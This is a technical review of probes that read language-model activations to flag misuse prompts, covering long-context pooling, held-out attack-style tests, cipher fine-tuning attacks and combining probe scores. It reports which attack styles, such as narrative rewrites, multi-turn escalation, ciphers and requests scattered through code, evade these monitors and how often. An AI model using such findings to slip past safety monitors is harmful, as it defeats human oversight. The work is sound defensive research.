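The training set was small and contained no long prompts. Its 3,175 examples were 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns of conversation. The breakdown doesn't list hard negatives separately, although the study describes training on some. To make long test prompts, the team added public code repositories to short coding requests until each prompt approached the model's context limit. The harmless long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens. The team built the long attacks similarly, putting a harmful request before the code, after it or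 just before the last repository.

The team chose each probe's threshold by minimising a weighted average of error rates on validation data, which again contained no long prompts. The weights were 50 for false positives on ordinary harmless prompts, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false positives on hard negatives. False positives on ordinary prompts had the largest weight because attacks are rare in real traffic. The team trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error.

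The table gives the results on long prompts. The last two columns show results from an earlier round of the study, where missed attacks had a weight of 1 instead of 5, which led to stricter thresholds and fewer flags.

| Design | Attacks missed (weight 5) | Harmless flagged (weight 5) | Attacks missed (weight 1) | Harmless flagged (weight 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 100% | 0.0% |
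| Linear, moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 4.76% | 4.19% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% | 92.21% | 0.0% |
| Trained as attention, scored with MultiMax | 0.0% | 43.97% | 2.16% | 3.82% |
| Trained and scored with MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.76% | 3.90% | 3.33% |
| Rolling attention (selected) | 3.03% | 1.23% | 9.96% | 0.37% |
| Trained as rolling attention, scored with MultiMax | 1.73% | 1.85% | 4.76% | 0.49% |

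Mean pooling and the attention probe both failed, as expected from the arithmetic. The attention probe missed 87.88 percent of the long attacks and flagged none of the harmless prompts. Kramár and colleagues say it flags too much on long inputs, but their results suggest it flags too little.

Replacing attention with a maximum after training removed the misses but raised false alarms to 43.97 percent. Much of that figure comes from the threshold. Under the stricter weighting, the same design flagged 3.82 percent of harmless prompts and missed 2.16 percent of attacks. The two results may come from different probes among the 100 trained, so the threshold may not account for the whole change. Even so, a threshold chosen on short prompts can be badly wrong for long ones, and a developer with some harmless long prompts could correct it without retraining.

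The rolling designs still do better when the comparison accounts for thresholds. Under the stricter weighting, the linear moving average and the rolling probe with MultiMax scoring both missed 4.76 percent of long attacks, but the moving average flagged 4.19 percent of harmless long prompts and the rolling probe flagged 0.49 percent. Pooling may not explain all of this difference, since the rolling probe also has a small neural network before the pooling step. Training settings may also have put the linear probes at a disadvantage. On a collection of public datasets, the team's linear probe had a median AUC of 0.814, while ordinary logistic regression from earlier research reached 0.944. The team attributes this gap to settings it had tuned for larger probes.

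Kramár's team selected the rolling probe with rolling scoring for its further experiments because the MultiMax results varied much more with the random starting point, even though MultiMax scoring gave a lower combined error. Choosing the best of 100 versions on validation data lowered the combined error only from 0.027 to 0.026 for the selected design, but from 0.076 to 0.054 for the probe trained and scored with MultiMax. A developer who can't train 100 versions has a good reason to prefer the more stable design.

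The number of long attacks behind these percentages is unclear. One table in the study's appendix lists 1,718 in the test set, but another passage describes removing 1,711 of 2,147 because they matched requests in the short training data, which leaves 436. Most of the published miss rates correspond to whole numbers out of 231, such as 7 of 231 for 3.03 percent and 203 of 231 for 87.88 percent. If 231 is right, the selected probe's true miss rate on such prompts could be from about 1.5 to 6 percent. Mean pooling and attention missed far too many attacks for this uncertainty to matter, but the data can't reliably rank a design that missed four attacks above one that missed seven.

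The way the attacks are built also favours maximums. A model's activation at one token depends only on that token and earlier ones, so when the harmful request comes first, the code after it doesn't change the request's activations. A maximum will therefore score the long prompt at least as high as the request alone. Attacks in the other two positions are a stronger test, because up to a million tokens of code come before the request, but the published rates combine all three positions.

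Every long attack also contained an intact request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on an earlier Anthropic system that scattered the pieces of a request through a codebase and asked the model to reassemble them. A ten-token window might then contain only one harmless-looking piece. Taking the maximum could still catch the attack if the activations at some later token reflected the reassembled request, but the Gemini tests don't measure this. The selected probe also missed about a quarter of attacks that escalated over several turns, so a good pooling rule doesn't solve other changes in context structure.

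### Training on long prompts and searching for better designs

An attention probe can work on long prompts if it has long training examples. The version that Kramár's team trained in this way missed 1.34 percent of long attacks and flagged 1.17 percent of harmless long prompts. The probe had enough capacity all along, and the first version failed because nothing in short texts had taught it sufficiently extreme weights. (The team ran this evaluation separately, and 1.34 percent isn't a whole number of misses out of 231, so the comparison with the other probes is approximate.)

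This training cost 22 times as much as training on short texts. If an activation has 4,000 numbers and each takes two bytes, one layer's activations for a million-token prompt take up 8 gigabytes. The full set of activations would not fit in the memory of the team's processors, so they had to build a system that moved data in and out during training. A developer might accept this cost for one long-context probe, but it is harder to justify for a set of route-specific probes or a search through thousands of designs.

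The team ran such a search with AlphaEvolve, using short texts for training. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program, tests each version and builds on those that score best. It started from a plain attention probe and produced about 2,500 designs. One early design was MultiMax with a learned weight for each head, which the system found without being given the idea. The best final design multiplies each value by a learned gate, then uses both the highest and the lowest result across the tokens. It missed 4.76 percent of long attacks and flagged 1.72 percent of harmless long prompts.

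These figures are not a clean test on unseen lengths, because the search compared designs on long attacks and so favoured those that handled them well. The team did later retrain the winning designs on the short training set. The study is inconsistent about whether the search used harmless long prompts. The main text excludes them, but the appendix gives them a weight in the search's objective. The final design was also sensitive to the threshold. Under the stricter weighting, it missed 30.30 percent of long attacks, three times as many as the selected rolling probe.

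Kramár and colleagues report that the AlphaEvolve search closed about half of the gap between the original attention probe and perfect performance, but they believe some of the early improvement was luck. When random starting points affect the score, a search that keeps the highest-scoring probes will favour lucky runs. They recommend tracking extra measures that the search does not optimise, and starting with small runs to find faults in the scoring. In their final comparison, the difference between the AlphaEvolve design and the selected rolling probe was not statistically significant.

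The combined errors that the team used for such rankings are 2.38 percent for the attention probe trained on long prompts, 2.53 percent for AlphaEvolve and 2.64 percent for the selected probe. These figures need some caution. Applying the weights of 50, 5 and 2 directly to the selected probe's nine published error rates gives about 4.2 percent rather than 2.64 percent, so the calculation must include some further step. The separate error rates are easier to interpret.

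### Results on shorter texts

Other studies have found the same problem with averages at much shorter lengths. *Speculative Probing* (Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, 2026) hid personal information in half of a set of documents of up to 2,048 tokens and built its own version of MultiMax to find it. This probe classified all 100 test documents correctly, while a probe that averaged the activations before scoring them was 72 percent accurate. The two probes used different layers, so pooling may not explain the whole gap. The training documents were as long as the test documents, so the experiment tested dilution, not transfer from short texts to long ones.

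*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) measured the effect of length more directly, in detecting false statements in a model's answers. For one of the models, Mistral-Nemo, max pooling's lead over mean pooling grew from 8.1 to 12.1 AUC points when the limit on answer length rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens.

On short texts, a probe that reads only the last token can outperform one that takes the average or maximum over all tokens. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tested probes in 20 domains with no text longer than 512 tokens. Reading only the last token gave an average AUC of 0.952, compared with 0.885 for max pooling and 0.853 for a mean over all tokens. If the last token's activation already reflects the whole text, scores from earlier tokens mostly add noise. Kramár's team also found that ordinary attention did slightly better than MultiMax on public datasets where the training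 and test examples were alike. A developer who monitors only short messages may therefore lose accuracy by adopting a design meant for million-token prompts.

Detectors that read text also do worse on longer inputs. *LongGuard* (2026) placed unsafe passages in harmless filler and tested six guardrail models, language models that judge whether a text is safe. As the texts grew from about 250 to 32,000 tokens, average recall fell by 41.3 percent in conversational filler, 34.7 percent in code and 33.0 percent in Chinese text. A developer therefore can't assume that an external classifier will catch whatever a probe misses in a long prompt.

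### Scoring a response during generation

A response monitor has to work before the response is complete so that it can stop the model partway through a harmful answer. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ system uses a linear probe that returns a new score after every token. Training this probe is difficult because each exchange between a user and the model in the training data has only one label, and nothing marks where the harm begins.

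Suppose two responses open with the same harmless paragraph on chemistry, then one gives instructions for a weapon and is labelled harmful, while the other explains a school experiment and is labelled harmless. If training penalises the probe equally at every token, the shared opening counts once as harmful and once as harmless, and the probe minimises its loss by giving it a probability of 0.5. The score should be low there, because nothing harmful has appeared yet. A monitor trained this way would score many harmless openings too high, and during generation a single flag blocks everything that follows.

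Cunningham and colleagues changed the training in two ways. They first smoothed the scores by averaging each one with those of the 15 tokens before it:

z(t) = (1/16) × [s(t) + s(t − 1) + … + s(t − 15)]

A single high score then has little effect unless its neighbours are also high. They next gave each position a weight that depends on its smoothed score:

weight(t) = exp(z(t)/τ) / Σ exp(z(j)/τ)

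The total loss is the sum, over all positions, of the ordinary loss multiplied by that position's weight. The temperature τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores, and the team set it to 1.

In an exchange with only two positions and smoothed scores of −4 and +4, the weights are about 0.0003 and 0.9997. If the exchange is harmful, the weighted loss is about 0.02, because the low score at the first position has almost no weight and the high score at the second is correct. If the exchange is harmless, the loss is about 4.02, because nearly all the weight falls on the second score, which is a false alarm. An equal average would give a loss of 2.02 in both cases, so it would penalise these scores equally whether they were right or wrong.

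The weights always add up to one, so a probe that gives low scores throughout a harmful exchange is still penalised. The largest share of the loss then falls on the position with the highest score, and training pushes that score up. Weighting by the absolute value of the score would not work, because it would penalise a confident and correct low score on a harmless opening.

When the probe is in use, an exponential moving average replaces the 16-token average because it requires storing only one number between tokens. Cunningham's team tested the changes on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the model. The probe read activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, with its threshold set to flag 0.1 percent of a public collection of ordinary conversations. Smoothing and weighting each reduced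 the share of attacks that succeeded, and using both reduced it most, to about 1.4 percent. Using fewer layers gave worse results, which suggests that a single middle layer, as in the Gemini study, may leave out useful information.

Some false alarms remain under this training. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel et al., 2026), which has several Anthropic co-authors, argues that softmax weighting and hard maximums both let a few technical terms dominate the decision in harmless scientific conversations. Its alternative trains on the average of the eight highest-scoring 16-token windows and penalises uneven scores within harmless exchanges. At a 1 percent false-positive rate, it improved recall by 35.55 percent relative to strong probes that also score during generation.

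Because the windows overlap, eight of them are weaker evidence of agreement than eight separate windows would be. Windows that start one token apart share 15 of their 16 tokens, so one extreme token raises 16 windows at once and can account for all eight. The penalty on uneven scores may therefore explain much of the design's benefit. The weapons-related exchanges in the study averaged about 3,000 tokens. On general datasets averaging about 300 tokens, the gain over Constitutional Classifiers++ was small, and the best of the other probes sometimes did slightly better.

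Neither study tested its method on texts near a million tokens long. Cunningham and colleagues cut the texts in their probe analysis at 20,000 tokens, and their monitor flags a response if the running score crosses the threshold at any point, so it still takes a maximum over positions. If false alarms arose independently along a text, a rate of 0.1 percent at 20,000 tokens would become about 5 percent at a million. The Gemini study's linear moving average used similar scoring but was trained without the smoothing and weighted loss, and it had a high false-positive rate on long prompts. Smoothing and the weighted loss might lower that rate considerably, since they penalise isolated high scores during training, but this would need to be tested on long prompts.

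## Testing probes on attack styles they were not trained on

A probe that works on long prompts can still miss a harmful request in an unfamiliar style, such as a story or a slowly escalating conversation. Developers can't collect every style in advance because users keep inventing new ones. In a held-out-route test, developers set aside one of the styles they already have and measure how well a probe trained on the others detects it. Probes usually do much worse on this test than on ordinary ones, though results vary widely between attack styles.

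### Running the test

A developer with examples of several attack styles can run the test in six steps:

1. Group the harmful examples by attack style, keeping all versions of the same template together.
2. Remove one group from all the data used to train the probe, choose between versions of it or set its threshold.
3. Train the probe on the remaining groups and on harmless examples.
4. Set the threshold so that the probe flags a fixed share of separate harmless examples, such as 1 percent.
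5. Measure recall on the removed group.
6. Return that group to the data, remove the next one, and repeat until every group has had its turn.

The fixed false-positive rate in step 4 makes the results comparable. Some of the harmless examples should come from sources not used in training, because unfamiliar harmless text can cause false alarms.

Suppose recall on five attack styles is 95, 93, 90, 88 and 14 percent. The average is 76 percent, but an attacker who tries several styles will soon find the fifth, so the developer should report the worst result as well as the average. With only 50 examples of a style, however, a measured recall of 80 percent is compatible with a true recall from about 67 to 89 percent. The lowest of several such measurements will tend to be too low, so it makes sense to collect more examples of the worst style and measure it again.

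### Why random splits give better results

The more common method is to mix all the examples together and keep a random fifth for testing. This works badly for attack data, which people usually produce by combining a list of requests with a list of templates. For example, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*. A random split would put about 28 versions of each request in the training set and 7 in the test set, and every attack method would appear in both. A probe can score well on such a test by recognising requests and templates it has already seen. Near-duplicates cause the same problem, which is why Kramár's team discarded long attacks whose requests matched ones in the short training data.

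Even without duplicates, each dataset has distinctive wording and formatting. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much this inflates results. The study combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47 percent of them malicious. The malicious prompts included plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads, such as an email. Fomin merged two similar datasets, then trained 17 linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B, leaving out a different dataset each time.

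The probe had an AUC of 0.996 when the training and test data were split at random, but 0.912 on datasets left out of training. Recall on the main password-extraction dataset fell from 99.5 to 79.4 percent, while accuracy on SafeGuard, a mixed dataset, fell only from 97.9 to 96.7 percent. The probe wrongly flagged 0.8 percent of harmless emails from the Enron company archive when other Enron emails were in the training data, and 17.4 percent when they were not. AUC also fell on left-out datasets for three other models, by 0.080 to 0.165.

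Eleven of the 17 datasets were either entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe could label their prompts correctly just by identifying which dataset they came from. A separate classifier did identify a prompt's dataset from the same activations 89.1 percent of the time, which shows that this was easy. But this can't fully explain the drop in accuracy, because accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets that contained both kinds of prompt.

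Fomin also found that 10.5 percent of prompts, all of them harmless, had exact copies in another dataset. Leaving out one dataset doesn't remove the copies in the others, so some of the false-positive rates may still be too low.

Leaving one dataset out of training may not remove its attack style. When Fomin left out AdvBench, a collection of plain harmful requests, the similar HarmBench stayed in the training data, and vice versa. Recall on the two together was 71.1 percent when only one was left out at a time, but 44.6 percent when both were. For jailbreaks and prompt injections, leaving out the whole category made almost no further difference. Recall can also vary within a style, as the probe caught 90.8 percent of AdvBench but 42.8 percent of HarmBench when each was left out separately. Developers should therefore test with individual datasets left out as well as whole styles.

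The choice of false-positive rate matters just as much. The table gives recall on left-out datasets at three false-positive rates. Fomin measured these rates on the purely harmless datasets.

| False-positive rate | Plain harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Injections in documents and emails | Injections in tool results | Password extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 45.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% | 24.3% | 11.5% |
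| 3.0% | 63.9% | 55.6% | 60.4% | 87.9% | 54.1% |
| 4.4% | 67.0% | 62.7% | 64.9% | 94.5% | 63.4% |

At a false-positive rate of 0.4 percent, the probe missed more than half of the attacks in every category, despite an AUC of 0.912.

The high recall on tool injections, where a program's output contains the hidden instruction, should also be treated with caution. None of the five purely harmless sources is a collection of tool-use conversations, so the probe may have been reacting to the unusual format. Recall on this dataset also varied between models. At the standard threshold of 0.5, it was 98.9 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and zero for a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters.

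### Gemini's results by attack style

Kramár and colleagues tested their cyber-misuse probes on three attack styles. For known jailbreaks, they altered their short test attacks using published methods, such as adding an optimised string of characters. For narrative attacks, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro work each harmful request into a story, and a second model checked that the story still drew a harmful response. The multi-turn attacks were synthetic conversations that began harmlessly or ambiguously and became openly malicious.

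The training data excluded two attack styles, known jailbreaks and narrative attacks. It is unclear whether the team also excluded them from the validation data used to set thresholds. According to one table in the study, it did, but another table lists validation examples for both styles.

The table includes Gemini 2.5 Flash, which judged the text of each prompt directly. The table's last column shows how often each detector flagged multi-turn hard negatives, which are conversations about security that never become malicious.

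| Detector | Plain short attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Narrative attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Multi-turn hard negatives flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.69% | 70.48% | 47.56% | 63.32% | 8.20% |
| Linear, moving average | 11.37% | 2.95% | 14.15% | 5.41% | 75.41% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 2.40% | 43.39% | 35.91% | 3.28% |
| Rolling attention (selected) | 8.58% | 2.41% | 42.46% | 26.25% | 11.48% |
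| Trained as rolling attention, scored with MultiMax | 8.12% | 3.58% | 22.97% | 22.01% | 11.48% |
| AlphaEvolve, early design | 9.28% | 42.28% | 28.07% | 33.20% | 1.64% |
| AlphaEvolve, final design | 9.74% | 11.28% | 27.61% | 32.05% | 6.56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 8.74% | 20.65% | 13.51% | 19.67% |

The linear mean probe missed 70.48 percent of known jailbreaks and the linear moving average probe missed 2.95 percent, although both flagged about 1 percent of ordinary short prompts. Many jailbreak methods add text around a request, so averaging over the whole prompt evidently hid the signal, as with long prompts, even though the signal transferred to these attacks.

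The selected probe missed a smaller share of known jailbreaks (2.41 percent) than of plain attacks (8.58 percent), possibly because some jailbreak methods make a request look more suspicious. The low average could still hide a weakness against a particular method. The test set lists 17,108 jailbreak prompts and 918 plain attacks, or about 19 jailbreak prompts for each plain one. If the jailbreak prompts came from 19 equally common methods, the probe could miss 45 percent of the prompts from one method and none from the others, and its average miss rate would still be 2.4 percent. Separate miss rates for each method would show whether the probe has such a weakness.

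Narrative attacks were much harder to detect. The selected probe missed 42.46 percent of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.65 percent. Part of this gap may be because Flash was more likely to flag anything about hacking, since it also flagged 14.09 percent of short hard negatives, compared with 6.71 percent for the selected probe. Scored with MultiMax, the rolling probe also missed fewer narrative attacks than the selected probe (22.97 percent) but flagged more short hard negatives (12.75 percent). The stories were not adapted to any particular probe, so these figures measure detection of an unfamiliar style, not of attacks by someone who knows how the monitor works.

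The training data contained 41 multi-turn attacks, so these were not a held-out route. The training and test conversations were also generated in the same way. The selected probe still missed 26.25 percent of the multi-turn attacks, so it learned little from the 41 examples among 3,175, and real attackers' conversations could be even harder to detect. The linear moving average missed only 5.41 percent, but it flagged 75.41 percent of the multi-turn hard negatives, so it seems to have reacted to almost any long discussion of security. The published false positive rates on these hard negatives all match whole numbers out of 61. If there were 61 hard negatives, the selected probe flagged seven of them (11.48 percent), and its true false positive rate could be anywhere from about 6 to 22 percent.

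No detector had the lowest error rate in every column. Different thresholds explain some of this, but not all. The final AlphaEvolve design flagged fewer short harmless prompts of both kinds than the selected probe and missed fewer narrative attacks (27.61% versus 42.46%), but it missed more than four times as many known jailbreaks. A developer who compared them on only one of these attack styles would choose the worse probe for the other. Two probes with such differences could be useful together if they miss different attacks, but separate error rates can't show whether they do.

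### Narrow training and poor transfer

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found far worse transfer with narrower training data. The study covered seven open models of 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe learned to separate Alpaca, a dataset of harmless instructions, from one of two harmful datasets. Accuracy was at least 98.8 percent on new examples from the same datasets. On unseen datasets, the probes caught 0 to 30.5 percent of HarmBench and 0.4 to 43.4 percent of AdvBench.

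A badly placed threshold can't fully explain these results. One probe, on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, flagged 20.8 percent of the harmless requests in Dolly, an unseen dataset, but only 16.5 percent of the harmful requests in HarmBench.

Wang and colleagues ran three experiments to find out what the probes had learned:

- They trained a simple classifier that counts words and short phrases and ignores activations. On random splits, its accuracy was between 84 and 100 percent, so a high score on such a test doesn't require any information from inside the model.
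- They replaced the dangerous words in harmful requests with harmless ones and kept the grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63 to 92 percent of the altered requests. When the team reworded those requests without changing their harmless meaning, the probes flagged at most 17.3 percent.
- They tested harmless questions containing alarming words, such as one about how to kill a computer process. The probes flagged 40 to 80 percent.

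The probes had therefore learned to detect phrasing and vocabulary more than harm. This could also explain why one of them did worse than chance on new data. If most of the harmful training examples were questions and the harmless ones were commands, a probe could learn to flag questions. It would then miss the many harmful commands in AdvBench and flag the harmless questions in Dolly.

The models contained the information the probes needed to do better. When Wang's team asked three of the models directly whether a request was safe, they answered correctly at least 96.5 percent of the time. But the training data had only one harmless and one harmful dataset and no hard negatives, so the probes could separate the classes almost perfectly by phrasing, without using that information.

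Two of the studies tested the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the same two datasets, although they used different kinds of probe and some different samples. Wang and colleagues' better probe caught 41.7 percent of AdvBench and 29.0 percent of HarmBench. Fomin's probes, trained on 16 datasets, caught 90.8 and 42.8 percent. But when both datasets were absent from the training data, Fomin's probes caught 44.6 percent of the two combined, much closer to the results of Wang and colleagues' more narrowly trained probe. Training on a closely related dataset apparently helped more than the general variety of the training data.

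Kirch and colleagues ran an earlier version of the held-out-route test, but all their prompts were harmful, and their probes predicted whether an attack would get a harmful answer. On random splits, accuracy was at least 70 percent for all five models and above 80 percent for three. The researchers then took the ten most successful attack methods and left one out of training at a time. Average accuracy on the missing method was typically below 70 percent and often below the 50 percent expected from guessing. The probes transferred better only on a Mistral model with little safety training.

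They concluded that different jailbreaks exploit different features of a prompt, which would be evidence for several routes in the sense of internal computation. A simpler possible explanation for the gap is that the probes learned to recognise the attack method. Success rates on Llama 3.1 8B had a median of 4 percent across methods and a maximum of 40 percent, so recognising the method could help a probe predict success in a random split, but not for a method it had never seen. Under either explanation, a monitor trained to recognise harmful requests might still detect all of these attacks, because it doesn't have to predict which ones will work.

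### Ciphers and successful transfer

The best results on unseen attacks come from *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra et al., 2025). Some companies let customers fine-tune a model, that is, train it further on their own data. An attacker can use harmless examples to teach the model a cipher, then train it to answer harmful questions in that cipher. The encoded text looks like nonsense or innocent verse, so OpenAI's moderation service, which judges text, caught between 0 and 0.2 percent of the harmful prompts in the tests.

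To answer an enciphered question, the model has to work out what it means, so the meaning should appear in its activations even though it is hidden in the text. Youstra's team fine-tuned separate copies of Llama 3.1 70B for harmless purposes and for several ciphers. They then trained one linear probe on last-token activations from many of these copies. The training data covered four ciphers, and the test data added three more:

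| Unseen cipher | Relation to the training ciphers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| WALNUT52 | Same letter-substitution method with a different key | 96.8% |
| EndSpeak | Hides words in verse, as one training cipher does, but in a different position | 99.3% |
| Keyed Polybius | A family absent from training | 99.5% |

On three unseen sets of harmless prompts, accuracy was at least 99.6 percent, so the probes didn't achieve high recall by flagging everything. The harmful test prompts also differed from the training prompts, which rules out simple memorisation of requests.

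The new family was perhaps not very different from the training ciphers, since Keyed Polybius is a substitution cipher and the training ciphers already included substitution. A more serious problem is that the harmful prompts in this test were all in cipher, while the harmless ones were all in plain text. Youstra and colleagues deliberately did not define harmless use of the cipher-trained models. The probe could therefore have succeeded by detecting enciphered text, or the fine-tuning that taught the model to read it, without detecting harm.

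Youstra's team found that a probe trained only on plain text did badly on unseen ciphers. Adding one cipher family to the training data improved it dramatically, and adding more families helped further. They took this as evidence that the probe had learned a signal for harm that does not depend on the cipher, but the same pattern would appear if it had learned to treat all enciphered text as harmful. They also found 100 perpendicular directions that each separated the harmful and harmless classes perfectly, as would be expected if the classes differed in many ways besides harm. Adding the strongest direction to the activations made the model answer a hacking question it would normally refuse, but in the published examples, subtracting a large multiple of that direction did too.

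Testing the probes on harmless questions in the same ciphers would show whether they detect harm or only the cipher. A cipher detector might be enough for a company that sees no legitimate reason for customers to teach a model a cipher. Even so, these results are not evidence that harm probes transfer to new attack styles in general.

### What makes transfer more likely

Probes seem most likely to transfer when the new attack changes the text around a request but leaves the request intact, as many known jailbreaks do, because the signal they were trained to detect is still present. A narrative attack rewrites the request itself, so there may be no passage that resembles a plain attack. Detection then depends on the model representing the story's purpose much as it represents a plain attack. This explanation fits the Gemini results, where most probes missed far more narrative attacks than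 known jailbreaks.

How well a probe detects attacks also depends on the position at which it reads the activations. In Fomin's study, a probe that read the last token of the user's message caught 71.4 percent of one set of email injections and 42.8 percent of HarmBench. When it read the last token of the formatting after the message, it caught 29.1 and 65.0 percent. No combination of layer and position worked best for every dataset. These results use a threshold of 0.5 rather than a common false-positive rate, but they suggest that two probes reading different positions could cover more styles than either alone. A failed test also doesn't prove that the model lacks a usable signal, since the probe may have read the wrong position.

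### Repairing a probe after a miss

When an attack gets past a probe, the developer should first find out why, because the repair depends on the cause. If the missed attacks still score higher than harmless texts of the same kind, a lower threshold may be enough. If some tokens score highly but the final score is low, the developer needs a different rule for pooling token scores. That change would have fixed the linear mean probe's failure on known jailbreaks without any new data. If no token scores highly, the probe hasn't learned the relevant signal and needs to be trained on new examples.

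A few examples can help a lot, as about 50 did for Zhao and colleagues' Qwen2 detector. But even with 41 multi-turn attacks in the Gemini training data, a quarter of such attacks went undetected. Those 41 made up only about 2 percent of the harmful examples, so giving them extra weight might have helped.

The new data should also include harmless requests in the same style, or the probe may simply learn to flag every story.

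Adjusting existing data is a poor substitute for collecting more. Fomin tried seven standard methods for reducing a classifier's dependence on particular datasets, including giving rare datasets more weight and removing the directions that best identified each dataset. The methods changed overall performance on left-out datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 percentage points. Removing the directions lowered performance the most, probably because some of them also carried information about harm. This method raised accuracy on one set of email injections by 21.4 points but lowered it on tool injections by 34.4.

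A retrained probe can therefore stop detecting one route when it learns to detect another. Adding a separate probe for the missed style avoids this, because the original probe and its threshold stay the same, but it produces more false alarms. If the original flags 1 percent of harmless requests and the new one flags 0.2 percent, a system that acts on either could flag up to 1.2 percent. A new probe may also be wasted effort if attackers soon abandon the style. Retraining makes more sense when the new style shares a signal with existing ones, or when the developer has several small probes that could be combined.

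Training a probe to detect one attack style may do little to help it detect others. An attention probe that Kramár's team trained on long prompts caught nearly all long attacks, but it still missed 35.50 percent of narrative attacks and 29.34 percent of multi-turn attacks, compared with 43.39 and 35.91 percent for the original attention probe. These modest gains may come from a looser threshold, since the new probe also flagged 0.6 percent of ordinary short prompts, up from 0.3 percent.

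After any repair, the developer has to repeat the held-out-route test on all the styles. This is quick for linear probes, and Fomin reports that each training run took minutes once the activations were available. A style used in the repair can no longer serve as a test of unfamiliar attacks. If developers train on every new attack as soon as they find it, they will eventually have nothing left to test on, so it makes sense to reserve a few styles that nobody uses for training, choosing designs or setting thresholds.

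## Combining several probe scores into one decision

If a developer adds a second probe for an attack style that the first one misses, each text gets two scores. The monitor must either flag the text or let it pass, so the developer needs a rule for combining the scores. The benefit also depends on how often both probes miss the same attacks.

### Combination rules

The simplest rule is to flag a text if any probe flags it. This suits probes that each detect a different route to harmful output, because a low score on a malware probe doesn't make a romance scam less likely.

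Another rule averages the probes' logits, which are their scores before the sigmoid function. Averaging works well when all the probes are trained to detect the same thing and make somewhat different errors, since those errors partly cancel. It works badly when each probe detects a different route. If one of ten probes gives a text +6 and the others each give it −2, the average is −1.2, so a threshold of zero misses the text. Mean pooling across tokens hides a short attack in a long prompt in the same way.

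The earlier two-number example shows another limit of averaging.

| Request | Probe A logit | Probe B logit | Average logit | Average after sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, first route | 2 | −4 | −1 | 0.45 |
| Harmful, second route | −4 | 2 | −1 | 0.45 |
| Ordinary harmless | −2 | −2 | −2 | 0.12 |
| Hard negative | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0.27 |

The hard negative and both harmful requests have the same average logit. An average of linear probes that read the same activation is also a linear probe, so it can't draw a boundary that a single linear probe couldn't. As shown earlier, flagging a request when either probe flags it gets all four cases right. Averaging the sigmoid outputs with a threshold of about 0.35 also gets all four right, because the sigmoid compresses very low scores, so a single very low score pulls the average down less.

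A weighted sum lets the developer give more weight to a more reliable probe. The scores need a common scale first, since a probe whose logits are typically twice as large will otherwise have twice the influence. One solution is to replace each score with the share of harmless texts that score lower on the same probe. Weighted sums and averages are also vulnerable to deliberate attacks. If unusual wording results in a score of −8 on one probe and +4 on another, the average is −2 and the text passes, even though the second probe flagged it.

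The last option is to train a second classifier that takes the probes' scores as input. A logistic regression would learn the weights of a weighted sum, while a small decision tree could learn conditions, such as flagging a text with a moderate malware score only if its concealment score is high. GAVEL's rules are similar conditions written by hand. The developer should train the second classifier on texts that the probes didn't train on, because probes are more accurate on their own training data and the classifier would learn to rely on their scores too much.

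A test on a held-out route must also exclude that route from the second classifier's training data. Otherwise the classifier can learn which probe responds to it. Even with this precaution, training may give almost no weight to a probe that adds little on familiar attack styles but is the only one that would detect a new style.

### The false-positive budget

Suppose ten probes each flag 0.1 percent of harmless conversations, and the monitor acts on any conversation that at least one probe flags. The combined false-alarm rate is 0.1 percent if all ten flag the same conversations, and 1.0 percent if no two ever flag the same one. If the false alarms are independent, the rate is 1 − 0.999^10, or just under 1.0 percent. A service with a million harmless conversations a day could therefore have between 1,000 and 10,000 false alarms a day.

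If the developer doesn't know how the probes' false alarms overlap, the individual false alarm rates have to add up to 0.1 percent to guarantee a total of at most 0.1 percent. The developer could allow each of the ten probes 0.01 percent, or allow 0.055 percent for the most serious type of misuse and 0.005 percent for each of the other nine.

Stricter thresholds reduce recall. Suppose a probe's scores for harmful and harmless texts follow two bell curves of equal width, with averages four standard deviations apart. The probe catches 82 percent of harmful texts at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, but only 61 percent at 0.01 percent. Adding nine probes for rare routes and dividing the 0.1 percent equally among all ten could lower overall recall if most attacks follow the common route, because that route's probe would miss about twice as many of them.

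A developer can avoid some of this loss by running all ten probes on the same harmless texts and counting how many texts at least one probe flags. If the false alarms overlap, each probe can be allowed a false alarm rate above 0.01 percent. Testing the combined rate also takes less data. Finding no false alarms in 3,000 harmless texts shows, with 95 percent confidence, that the combined rate is below about 0.1 percent, while showing that one probe's rate is below 0.01 percent takes about 30,000 texts. Both results apply only to traffic that resembles the test texts.

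A rule that produces one combined score, such as an average, needs only one threshold, which the developer can set directly at 0.1 percent. A useless extra probe then lowers recall by adding noise to the score.

### Two Gemini probes together

The published error rates from the Gemini study's attack-style tests show how much a combined decision can depend on whether the probes miss the same attacks. Suppose a monitor flagged a prompt if either the final AlphaEvolve design or the selected rolling probe did. If the two probes miss shares a and b of a set of attacks, the share that both miss is between max(0, a + b − 1) and min(a, b). If the misses are independent, it is a × b.

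| Attacks | AlphaEvolve misses | Selected probe misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain short attacks | 9.74% | 8.58% | 0.8% | 8.58% |
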